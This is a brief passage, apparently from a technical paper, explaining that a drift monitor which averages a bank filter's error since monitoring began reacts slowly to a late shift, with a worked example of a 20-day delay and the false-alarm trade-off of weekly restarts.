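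This monitor and the one by Amoukou and colleagues both average the error since monitoring began, so the average rises slowly after a late shift. If the bank tolerates a rise of two points and the filter's error jumps by five after 30 days with no change, the average takes another 20 days to reach the limit, even if the error estimates are exact. Restarting the average every week would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.
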